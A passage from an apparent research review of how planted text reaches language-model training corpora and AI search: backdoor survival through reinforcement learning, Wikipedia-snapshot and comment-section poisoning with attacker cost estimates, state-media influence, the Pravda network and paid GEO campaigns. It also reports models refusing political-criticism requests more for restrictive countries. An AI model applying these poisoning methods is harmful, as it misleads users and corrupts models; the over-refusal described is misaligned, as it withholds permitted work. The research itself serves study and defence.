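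The closest test of this is Hu and colleagues' last training stage, a short run of reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks, repeated ten times. The planted behaviour survived almost unchanged in their largest model, although results for the middle-sized model ranged from 24% to 84% across three seeds. The behaviour was a fixed response to a trigger, so ordinary tasks would seldom elicit or correct it. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's political leanings matched its DPO data equally well before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. This hints that opinions may survive reinforcement learning too, but this stage dealt mainly with maths and code, and nobody had planted the leanings.

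Tasks like these don't reward the model for changing its printer preference, because neither brand earns a higher score. Reinforcement learning on open questions could have more effect. A grader that rewards balanced advice would make recommendations rarer, whereas one that rewards a clear choice could make a hidden preference visible again. If the tasks involved comparing real specifications and prices, the model might learn to rely on those instead of the brand name.

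## Can planted text reach a training corpus?

Planted text can probably reach a training corpus, but most of it would be lost on the way. For years, studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider could do so.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

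The first way is to buy expired domains that a dataset of captioned images links to. The maintainers of such datasets publish only links, and each user downloads the images from those links. Whoever buys an expired domain controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million. They bought some expired domains, served no images and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have tampered with.

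They found no sign that anyone had used the method. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts on it. The method also matters less for text, because Common Crawl keeps copies of the pages it visits, and buying a domain after the crawl doesn't change them.

The second way uses Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep whatever an article contained when it was copied. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to land just before it. From past editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles could get into a snapshot before anyone reverted them. The figure for other languages ranged from about 1% to 25%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that blocks on suspicious accounts would keep a real attacker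 well below these figures.

An edit captured in a Wikipedia snapshot can stay in training data for years. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3, a model released in late 2025, on Wikipedia text from March 2023. Wikipedia supplied only a tiny share of the pretraining text, but model-written questions based on Wikipedia passages made up 3% of the midtraining mix. Even so, Wikipedia has few articles about any one printer, so it is more useful to an attacker who wants to change a fact than to one who needs thousands of favourable comparisons.

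Common Crawl offers far more room for planted text. Carlini and colleagues also consider it harder to protect, because it has no trusted editors and a page can change completely between crawls for innocent reasons.

### From crawl to corpus

Many sites block crawlers, so text planted there never enters the corpus. Text can also be lost because Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts. *DeGenTWeb*, a study of machine-written websites (He and Govindan, 2026), points out that Common Crawl's archive therefore contains little text from pages built by scripts.

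Developers then use different programs to extract the main text. Olmo 3 uses Resiliparse. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, uses Trafilatura because Common Crawl's ready-made text still contains menus. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) adds a classifier to remove lines that don't belong to the narrative. The classifier might remove reader comments, but probably not a sales pitch in the article itself.

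The table follows Olmo 3's web text through the steps that Ettinger and colleagues describe. The last two columns are inferences from how each step works.

| Step | Documents left | Promotional text likely to go | Promotional text likely to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | 252.6 billion | Text on blocked sites or loaded by scripts | Text on ordinary public pages |
| Rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion | Known spam sites, stock spam phrases, very short pages, other languages | Fluent English reviews and buying guides |
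| Removal of exact and near copies | 9.8 billion | Copies of one press release | Differently worded articles |
| Removal of long repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Standard company descriptions | Short comments |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | Pages that score poorly for their topic | Clear answers and explanations |

The fall from 252.6 billion to 3.15 billion makes the odds for planted text look worse than they are, because the first figure counts the same pages repeatedly across 104 crawls. When several near-identical versions exist, the developers keep the most recent. A planted comment therefore stays if it is still on the page at the last crawl, but not if a moderator has deleted it by then.

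None of these steps checks whether a text is fair or true. Ettinger and colleagues trained their quality classifier to recognise text that resembles chatbot conversations and plain explanations of difficult subjects. A helpful-sounding buying guide may well resemble both. In one test by Graf and colleagues, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the same classifier, scoring about 300 times the minimum.

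The developers also repeated some of the highest-scoring pages up to seven times, so a passage planted on one of them could appear up to seven times in the training data. But they gave science and software much more weight than they have on the web, which leaves a smaller share for other subjects.

### The odds for a reader comment

Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate how likely it is that text left by an outsider on someone else's page will reach a corpus. They applied it to comments under articles and blog posts, multiplying three probabilities:

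$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment survives extraction}) \times P(\text{page survives filtering}).$$

For the first, they searched 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they took saved copies of such pages, replaced the real comments with short brand comparisons and ran the extraction program, which kept 71.9% of the comparisons. They then put the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3. The rule-based filters passed 28.8%, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained, so 5.5% of the pages passed all the filters.

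The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the corpus, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor, would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider that many feasible with automated posting.

Most of those 190,000 attempts would fail because the page has no comments. The estimate assumes that the attacker picks at random from all crawled pages. An attacker who tried only pages with comments, which are easy to identify, would need about 6,300 of them.

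Passing the filters seems to depend more on the rest of the page than on the comment. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from 5.5%. Rewording the planted text several times didn't significantly improve its chances of passing either.

They also compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool. This comparison makes the comments seem more significant than they are. It assumes that the attacker comments on every page that has comments, and it compares a share of crawled pages with a share of filtered documents. It also counts a 50-token comment as equal to a Wikipedia article, which averages about 550 tokens in that pool.

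### What the estimate leaves out

HalfLife assumes that every comment on a suitable page gets published and stays there, but many sites require an account, hold comments for approval or run spam filters. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to try about 840,000 random pages instead of 190,000. If moderators and spam filters then stopped nine comments in ten, the attacker would have to submit 63,000 comments instead of 6,300. Nobody seems to have measured what share of such comments they stop.

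The researchers posted comments only on their own test copies of WordPress, the most common platform, and simulated everything else, because a trial on live sites could have harmed them. Their sample also consists of pages Common Crawl had already visited, whereas a real planted comment is collected only if the crawler returns after it appears and before anyone removes it.

Other simplifications make the attack look harder than it is. The language filter removes most pages because they are not in English, but an attacker writing in English would not post on those pages. If nearly all English pages passed that filter and the other rates stayed the same, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take about 2,600 comments.

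The result also depends on one open pipeline. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) notes that the Nemotron-CC corpus skips rule-based filters for pages its classifiers have selected, which keeps more text without making the models worse. Rule-based filters rejected 71% of the comment pages in the HalfLife test, so a corpus built like Nemotron-CC might admit more of them. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes keeping only documents classed as high-quality, an approach that might admit fewer. *FLUX* (2026) says the main difficulty with rule-based filters is balancing quality against the amount of text kept. Commercial developers' crawlers and filters may differ from all of these.

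The target of 250 documents is a poor fit for a brand preference because it comes from a backdoor planted with much longer documents. A better target is 10,000 short texts, which might raise a base model's preference score by 11 points if the effect depends on the number of planted texts. At HalfLife's rates, getting that many into the corpus would take about 250,000 comments on pages that have comment sections. If the effect depends instead on the planted texts' share of the corpus, a corpus of ten trillion tokens would take about 50 million comments. Supervised fine-tuning might then remove most of the effect.

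### Rewriting by a model

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues added poison to pages that had passed all the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages tested | Still present after rewriting |
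|---|---|---|
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 310 | 1.0% |

A paraphrase is supposed to keep a text's meaning, so a brand claim can survive it, but the rewriting model replaces or drops the exact characters that gibberish depends on. Rewriting would stop most of the backdoors in these tests but only about a third of the brand claims, and the surviving claims would read like an encyclopedia. If a developer rewrote every page, an attacker would need about 9,700 comments instead of 6,300. These figures come from a single rewriting model and prompt, and another language model judged whether each brand claim survived.

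Rewriting is not universal. Ettinger and colleagues used natural text for Olmo 3's main pretraining stage and kept machine-written material for midtraining. They tried five kinds of synthetic text from Nemotron-CC and dropped four because ordinary web pages gave better results. Multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions were 5.9% of the midtraining mix, but they came only from forums on academic subjects, so discussions about which printer to buy would mostly have been left out.

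### Adverts and a company's own pages

Automated adverts fill most advertising slots on web pages, but their text almost never enters a corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text adverts. Of these slots, 93% were empty placeholders, because a script fetches the advert only when someone opens the page. When they loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts, most adverts appeared, but in separate frames that the crawler could not read as part of the page. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser.

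That test left out sponsored articles, which publishers put on the page as ordinary text. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of these "advertorials" in news outlets, includes one that promotes an anti-ageing serum through a conversational personal story. An extraction program would probably keep the story. Licensing articles from publishers would keep out anonymous comments, but a licensed archive could still contain advertorials unless someone removed them.

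A company can avoid all these obstacles by publishing on its own site, where it doesn't need permission and no moderator will delete the text. He and Govindan provide some evidence that such commercial pages get through the early filters. They counted only pages that passed the rule-based quality filter of Dolma, the forerunner of Olmo 3's corpus. About 85% of English pages with at least 200 tokens passed, and the older sites in the study with at least 15 passing pages included an HP shopping site. They estimate that 20.9% of the sites Common Crawl archived in early 2026 consisted mostly of machine-written text, up from 2.0% in late 2022. These sites sold goods or services more often than other sites did.

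He and Govindan did not apply the later quality classifier. As a rough guide, suppose that a company's English pages pass the rule-based and quality filters about 14% of the time, as the comment pages did in the HalfLife test. The 10,000 short texts in the earlier estimate would fit on 1,000 pages of 500 tokens each, and the company would have to publish about 7,400 pages for that many to pass. Adding the same amount of text to the corpus through comments on English-language sites would take about 100,000 comments, even if no moderator deleted any. However, a developer can exclude all the pages on the company's own site at once by blocking its domain.

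A press release puts the same text on many domains, but deduplication can remove most of the copies. Olmo 3's developers remove duplicates that appear on several sites with only the header or footer changed, so only one of 500 copies of a release might remain. Articles that journalists write from the release in their own words would also remain. No published study seems to have measured how many press releases, or articles based on them, end up in a training corpus.

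## Have governments already shifted models' political answers through training data?

Governments that control the press have probably already shifted some commercial models' political answers, mostly without trying to. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) provides the main evidence. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without state media and compare the answers, so the paper combines six studies. Only one, on a small open model, tests cause and effect. The others show that public training corpora contain state-written text, that commercial models have learned some of it, and that the models' answers lean in the expected direction.

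### State wording in public corpora

Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl, for documents that share long runs of words with articles in two collections of Chinese news. One collection has 530,694 newspaper articles that follow scripts from the central government, and the other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought.

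There were 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on sites that had presumably copied the wording, so a developer who blocked the state outlets' own domains would still collect most of the matching documents.

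Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages by outlet instead. They extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from two other public corpora. By this count, state media supply only 0.2% of Chinese pages. The two results are consistent, because 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The corpora and lists of outlets differ, so the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests how much a search by domain can miss.

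The share is much higher in some smaller languages. State media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. The share for Norwegian Nynorsk is 7.7%, but all of it comes from editorially independent outlets, so a high share does not always mean government control.

Li and colleagues found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages. Their share of state media jumped recently mostly because independent outlets supplied fewer pages. Many independent outlets began blocking crawlers in 2024, which removed text that would have competed with text from the controlled outlets.

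The choice of labels also affects the trend. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and under those labels the US government's Voice of America is classed as controlled. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

Commercial developers don't publish their corpora, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in the models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. These rates were at least as high as those for phrases typical of other Chinese web text, although the team estimated that the state phrases were harder to guess.

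This is good evidence that the models were trained on the phrases. It does not show that the phrases changed the models' answers to political questions, since a model can recite a slogan and still describe it as propaganda.

The team later repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed replies four times as long. The scoring program now looks for the right ending anywhere in a reply, so longer replies are more likely to contain a match. Larger models also memorise more text of every kind, so the increase doesn't show that developers are using more state media.

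### Further training on state news

The causal evidence comes from an experiment on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. Waight and colleagues continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media about similar subjects, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. They then fine-tuned all the copies on the same English instructions. They used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the fine-tuning.

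After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web documents also made its answers more favourable, but by less. When the team asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents both said it is. The copy trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the copy trained on scripted news said China is a democratic country that "fully reflects people's democracy".

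Because the copies differed only in their training text, the text must have caused the differences in their behaviour. But the conditions favoured a large effect. The Chinese documents came at the end of pretraining, with no other text mixed in, and the model had previously learned little Chinese that could counteract them. To save computing, Waight and colleagues also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they say the experiment shows a plausible mechanism and don't claim to know how closely it resembles commercial training.

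The 80% figure, like the preference score, is based on the number of wins, not their size. The answers about autocracy show that the change could be large, but they are only one example.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, whose writing systems both share some tokens with Chinese. With this pattern, the team could look for the same influence in commercial models.

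### The same question in two languages

If a commercial model has learned about China partly from Chinese state media, its answers should favour Beijing more in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of each. The assistants judged the answer originally written in Chinese to be more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

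The team then tested more systems, using language models as judges. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The same pattern appeared with questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question sites.

These models answered without searching the web, so the difference must come from their training, but it's harder to tell which part. Chinese text by ordinary people may also be more favourable to China, which would fit the smaller shift that ordinary web text produced in Llama 2. The state may be partly responsible for that too, because censorship removes critical text before a crawler can collect it. Alignment training could also work differently in the two languages.

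The last study extends the comparison to 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of their national language's speakers. The team asked about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language, then compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. Models gave more favourable answers in the national language where the press was less free. According to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the research, Claude 3 Sonnet's national-language answer was the more favourable one 75% of the time for countries with the least press freedom and 54% of the time for those with the most.

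This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that models answer more warmly in some languages, because the pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages. They accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state media control best explains all six.

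Alignment training can produce a similar pattern. In a *Fortune* article on Chinese censorship and AI models, Osmonbekov (2026) describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board, which independently reviews the company's decisions. The board asked ten commercial models to write political criticism, such as protest flyers against a national leader. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones, even though the testers were in Australia.

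Some refusals cited laws against insulting the monarch. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer about Xi. Since these models probably trained on much of the same web text, the refusals may come more from developers' safety training than from state media.

### Political leanings that nobody planted

Models also take political positions that no government has promoted. As discussed earlier under alignment training, Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in Olmo 3's training data, and model answers that leaned the same way. Their study, first released in September 2025 and later revised, also covers the training data of two other open models, Falcon2 and Pythia, which overlaps little with Olmo 3's.

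On average, only 5.4% of sampled pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with about 2.5% of documents used in alignment training. Every corpus had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, with 1.7 to 2.6 times as many in the pretraining data. The real imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in a test on news articles.

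Ceron and colleagues scored both models and their training data on eight policy issues. The correlation between a model's positions and its training data averaged 0.88. Pythia's was lower, at 0.66, partly because it gave many invalid answers. With only eight issues, a correlation of 0.66 could be due to chance.

The match between models' positions and their pretraining corpora can't show that each model learned its positions from its own data. The corpora are so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model's positions would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that their results do not establish cause. The study does show that a political lean in a model's answers is not, by itself, a sign that anyone planted text.

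### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of deliberate planting is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of producing their own. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimated that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, later repeated that figure. Few people read the sites, and one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder.

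The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI systems because it published so much for so few readers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that this tactic became known as "LLM grooming". The conclusion is plausible, but the sites could also have been meant for people and failed to attract them.

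NewsGuard then tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the chatbots debunked the stories in 48% of answers and gave no clear answer in 18%. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which suggests that the stories reached the answers through retrieval rather than training.

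Training is an unlikely explanation for those results because Common Crawl held very little of the Pravda network's English-language site before NewsGuard's audit. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, reports just 37 archived articles from the site in November 2024, four months before NewsGuard published the audit. The chatbots could still have learned the same claims from pages that developers collected with their own crawlers, or from the outlets that the network copies.

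By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab expects that they will "almost certainly" skew future models, but nobody has shown this. The pages cover many subjects. They mostly repeat text from elsewhere, so deduplication could remove many of them.

DFRLab tested which propaganda had reached an earlier model by giving the openings of known articles to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023. The model completed, almost word for word, part of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held almost 10,000 of the site's pages.

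Text can also reach training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's sites among Wikipedia's sources and in X's Community Notes, which users add to misleading posts. A claim that a Wikipedia editor took from a Pravda page could remain in a corpus even if the developer excludes all of the network's sites.

### Data voids and what the audits can show

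Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged NewsGuard's conclusions in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, repeating each from Manchester and Bern to get 416 answers.

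Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came from Copilot, and they appeared when a prompt closely matched a Pravda story that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is data voids, subjects with little reliable text for a chatbot's search to find, and not successful grooming.

That explains the citations well but is less informative about training, because counting links can't detect claims that a model learned in pretraining. Alyukov and colleagues also assume that successful grooming would produce citations for all kinds of prompts. But planted text should work best where it has the least competition, so citations concentrated in narrow prompts are consistent with both grooming and data voids. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose, and an article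 in Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe sites until AI systems summarise it.

Two audits in 2026 found higher rates than Alyukov and colleagues did. Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, 16.6% of answers used the organisation's material in a way that could spread its claims, and 52% rejected the claims. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model available only to developers, which the company no longer used. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), published in October by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested two models on subjects chosen because they were data voids.

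| Audit | What it tested | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories, ten chatbots | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts of three kinds, four chatbots | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 narratives from one organisation, five models | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, two models | 70% and 71% |

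The rates range from 5% to 71% largely because the auditors chose different questions, so they don't show a trend over time. They also don't measure how often ordinary users see such claims. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that when Katharina Bews of the German broadcaster NDR studied the network's German site, chatbots cited it for only two of 30 questions.

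The 2026 audits mainly concern retrieval. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos used the term "RAG poisoning", which means placing false material where a chatbot's web search will find it. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had four models consult a country's state media before answering questions about disputed territories, and the answers moved towards that country's claims. The shift was strongest with English-language articles, which governments write mainly for foreigners.

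### By-product and planting

Waight and colleagues studied articles that the Chinese state produced for newspaper readers and app users in China. They believe the articles' influence on language models has so far been "indirect and unintentional". A government that wants to persuade its citizens repeats the same phrases across many articles, keeps them free to read and censors the alternatives. These practices also make the government's phrases more common in the text that web crawlers collect. They have gone on for years, whereas Pravda's pages have been in Common Crawl in large numbers only since late 2024.

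Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot on a subject, words its main points consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and is spoken mainly in one country. The text need not be propaganda. In a smaller study, they found signs that public health agencies' vaccine schedules influence models in the same way.

The evidence of intent is better for Russia. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI", according to the AI Incident Database. Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company, describe a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with monthly edits meant to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms, according to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої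 наративи*, which cites Bloomberg.

These are statements of ambition from people who depend on Kremlin money, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Russian campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets. It is also unclear from the documents whether "train" meant changing the models' weights or just getting the pages into search results.

Intent affects what a developer can do about the text. If a network of sites was built to influence models, a developer can block its domains once someone identifies them. Wording that a state has spread through its whole press for years is harder to remove, because it also appears on thousands of ordinary sites, and deleting all of it could leave little political text in some languages.

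Models trained on crawls from 2025 onwards will be the first with many English Pravda pages available to train on. Researchers could switch off web search and ask an older and a newer version of the same model about stories the network spread before both versions' training cutoffs. If only the newer version repeated the stories, training would be a more likely explanation, especially if the stories had hardly appeared elsewhere. None of the four chatbot audits seems to have made this comparison.

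## Do commercial campaigns change what models learn or what they look up?

Commercial campaigns have changed what AI assistants look up, sometimes within a day, but nobody seems to have shown that one has changed a commercial model's weights. The trade behind these campaigns is called generative engine optimization (GEO). *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) credits Aggarwal and colleagues with introducing GEO in a study of how to write a page so that AI answers feature it more prominently. That study dealt with pages an AI search engine had already found, so GEO began as a way to influence retrieval, not training.

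### What GEO clients buy

Agencies sell text that assistants tend to repeat and space for it on sites that assistants tend to read. Evan Bailyn, who runs the agency First Page Sage, described his method in a *Wall Street Journal* column that Mint republished. His firm puts a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, most of which belong to other clients. For example, several company blogs might call one maker's hot tub "highest-rated for sciatica" so that ChatGPT picks up the phrase when someone asks for the best tub for that condition.

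Bailyn says that 44% of the visitors other sites and apps send to his clients now come from AI, and that a year earlier 90% came from Google. He sells GEO, and his figures don't show how many of those visitors came because of it. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, counted more than 230 million visits a month from chatbot links by September 2025, three times as many as a year before. Companies that bought no GEO would have shared in that growth.

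Ahrefs, which also sells to marketers, studied ChatGPT's recommendations in December 2025. According to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*, the chatbot relied on blogs and online lists about 67% of the time, and nearly 80% of the blog posts it cited had been updated that year. Many of those updates were probably too recent to be in the model's training data.

Some marketers worry that rivals will use the same methods against them. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* describes how a competitor could pay for hostile forum posts, reviews and comparison pages. Two agency heads interviewed for the article disagreed about whether this works, and neither offered measurements. Jordan Parkes of ZeroClick Labs said that competitors can't really lower a brand's rank in ChatGPT but can damage its reputation. Charlie Terry of CEEK said that influencing answers about an established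 brand is much harder than many people assume.

The most detailed evidence on the trade comes from China. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They looked up the other brands those accounts promoted, searched for more accounts promoting the same brands, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it showed signs of coordination, such as posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They collected articles from 1,985 accounts on three publishing platforms and classed 466,357 of the articles as paid promotion. They inferred that the articles were paid for, except for the two they had bought themselves, though a human annotator agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample.

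Most clients sell ordinary goods and services, such as skincare and exam courses. The typical article is a listicle that ranks the client first and has a shopper's question as its title, such as which brand of liver-support tablets is best. On the network's main accounts at Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, listicles grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. The median network account there has nine followers, so the network depends on search engines and assistants to find its articles.

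For one bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles between June 2024 and September 2026. Of these, 896 were rankings, including a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the client brand as king. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs. The brand or the hierarchy appeared in the titles of 51 of the 98 references for its answers.

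Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants nine shopping questions. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The share rises to 20% if it also counts copies of network articles on other sites and any page that names the client, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. For Wenxin, the two shares were 18% and 38%. ChatGPT cited no page that the researchers could trace to the network, though 16% of its cited pages named the client. The researchers chose questions that the network was already targeting, so these shares don't apply to shopping questions in general.

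### Answers that changed within days or weeks

In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Developers don't train and release a new model in a day, so the assistants must have found the article by searching. The topic was also a data void, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for it is a flat line.

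Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with her own article, but the assistant she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because his BBC story and several blog posts had repeated his claim by then. The BBC story may have strengthened the claim even though it said the claim was false.

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University tested the same weakness with more controls. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (October 2026), the study's three main topics were an invented "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The team first checked that ten AI search tools had no information on the invented topics. In April 2026 they posted one article per topic on each of nine sites that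 the tools often cited. Every article contained made-up names or numbers so the team could recognise its influence in an answer.

The last two columns of the table cover only the tools that cited the articles, from the day each first did so.

| Topic | Tools that cited the articles within seven days | Later answers citing them | Later answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
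| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion question | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The keyboard was as new to the web as the protocol, but far fewer tools cited it. This may be because a question about keyboards also brings up pages about real ones, whereas nothing else on the web is about the Cactus Gravity Protocol. The experiment can't confirm this, because the topic, the competing text and the type of question all differed between the two cases.

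The team also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote another invented topic. The vendor published 13 posts in 28 minutes, and ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited one of them within an hour. One purchase is too few to estimate a success rate.

Where the text appeared mattered a great deal. Forty posts on the team's own WordPress site got no citations in a week. But a week may be too short for a new site, judging by a test that the marketer Deana Burke ran in summer 2026. According to it-daily's *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf*, she bought a web address for $11.25 on 2 July, built a three-page site for a fictional deodorant called Morrowen, and published one post about it on Substack.

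Three weeks later, ChatGPT and other models started recommending the deodorant, according to MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026). The e-commerce vendor Dataiads reports a narrower effect. ChatGPT, with browsing switched on, put Morrowen first in all four answers to two very specific questions, but Claude and Gemini never named it, and the established brand Native still dominated the answers to 13 broader questions. Four answers from one assistant are the basis for this well-known example of ChatGPT recommending a fake brand over real products, which is how Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) presents the case.

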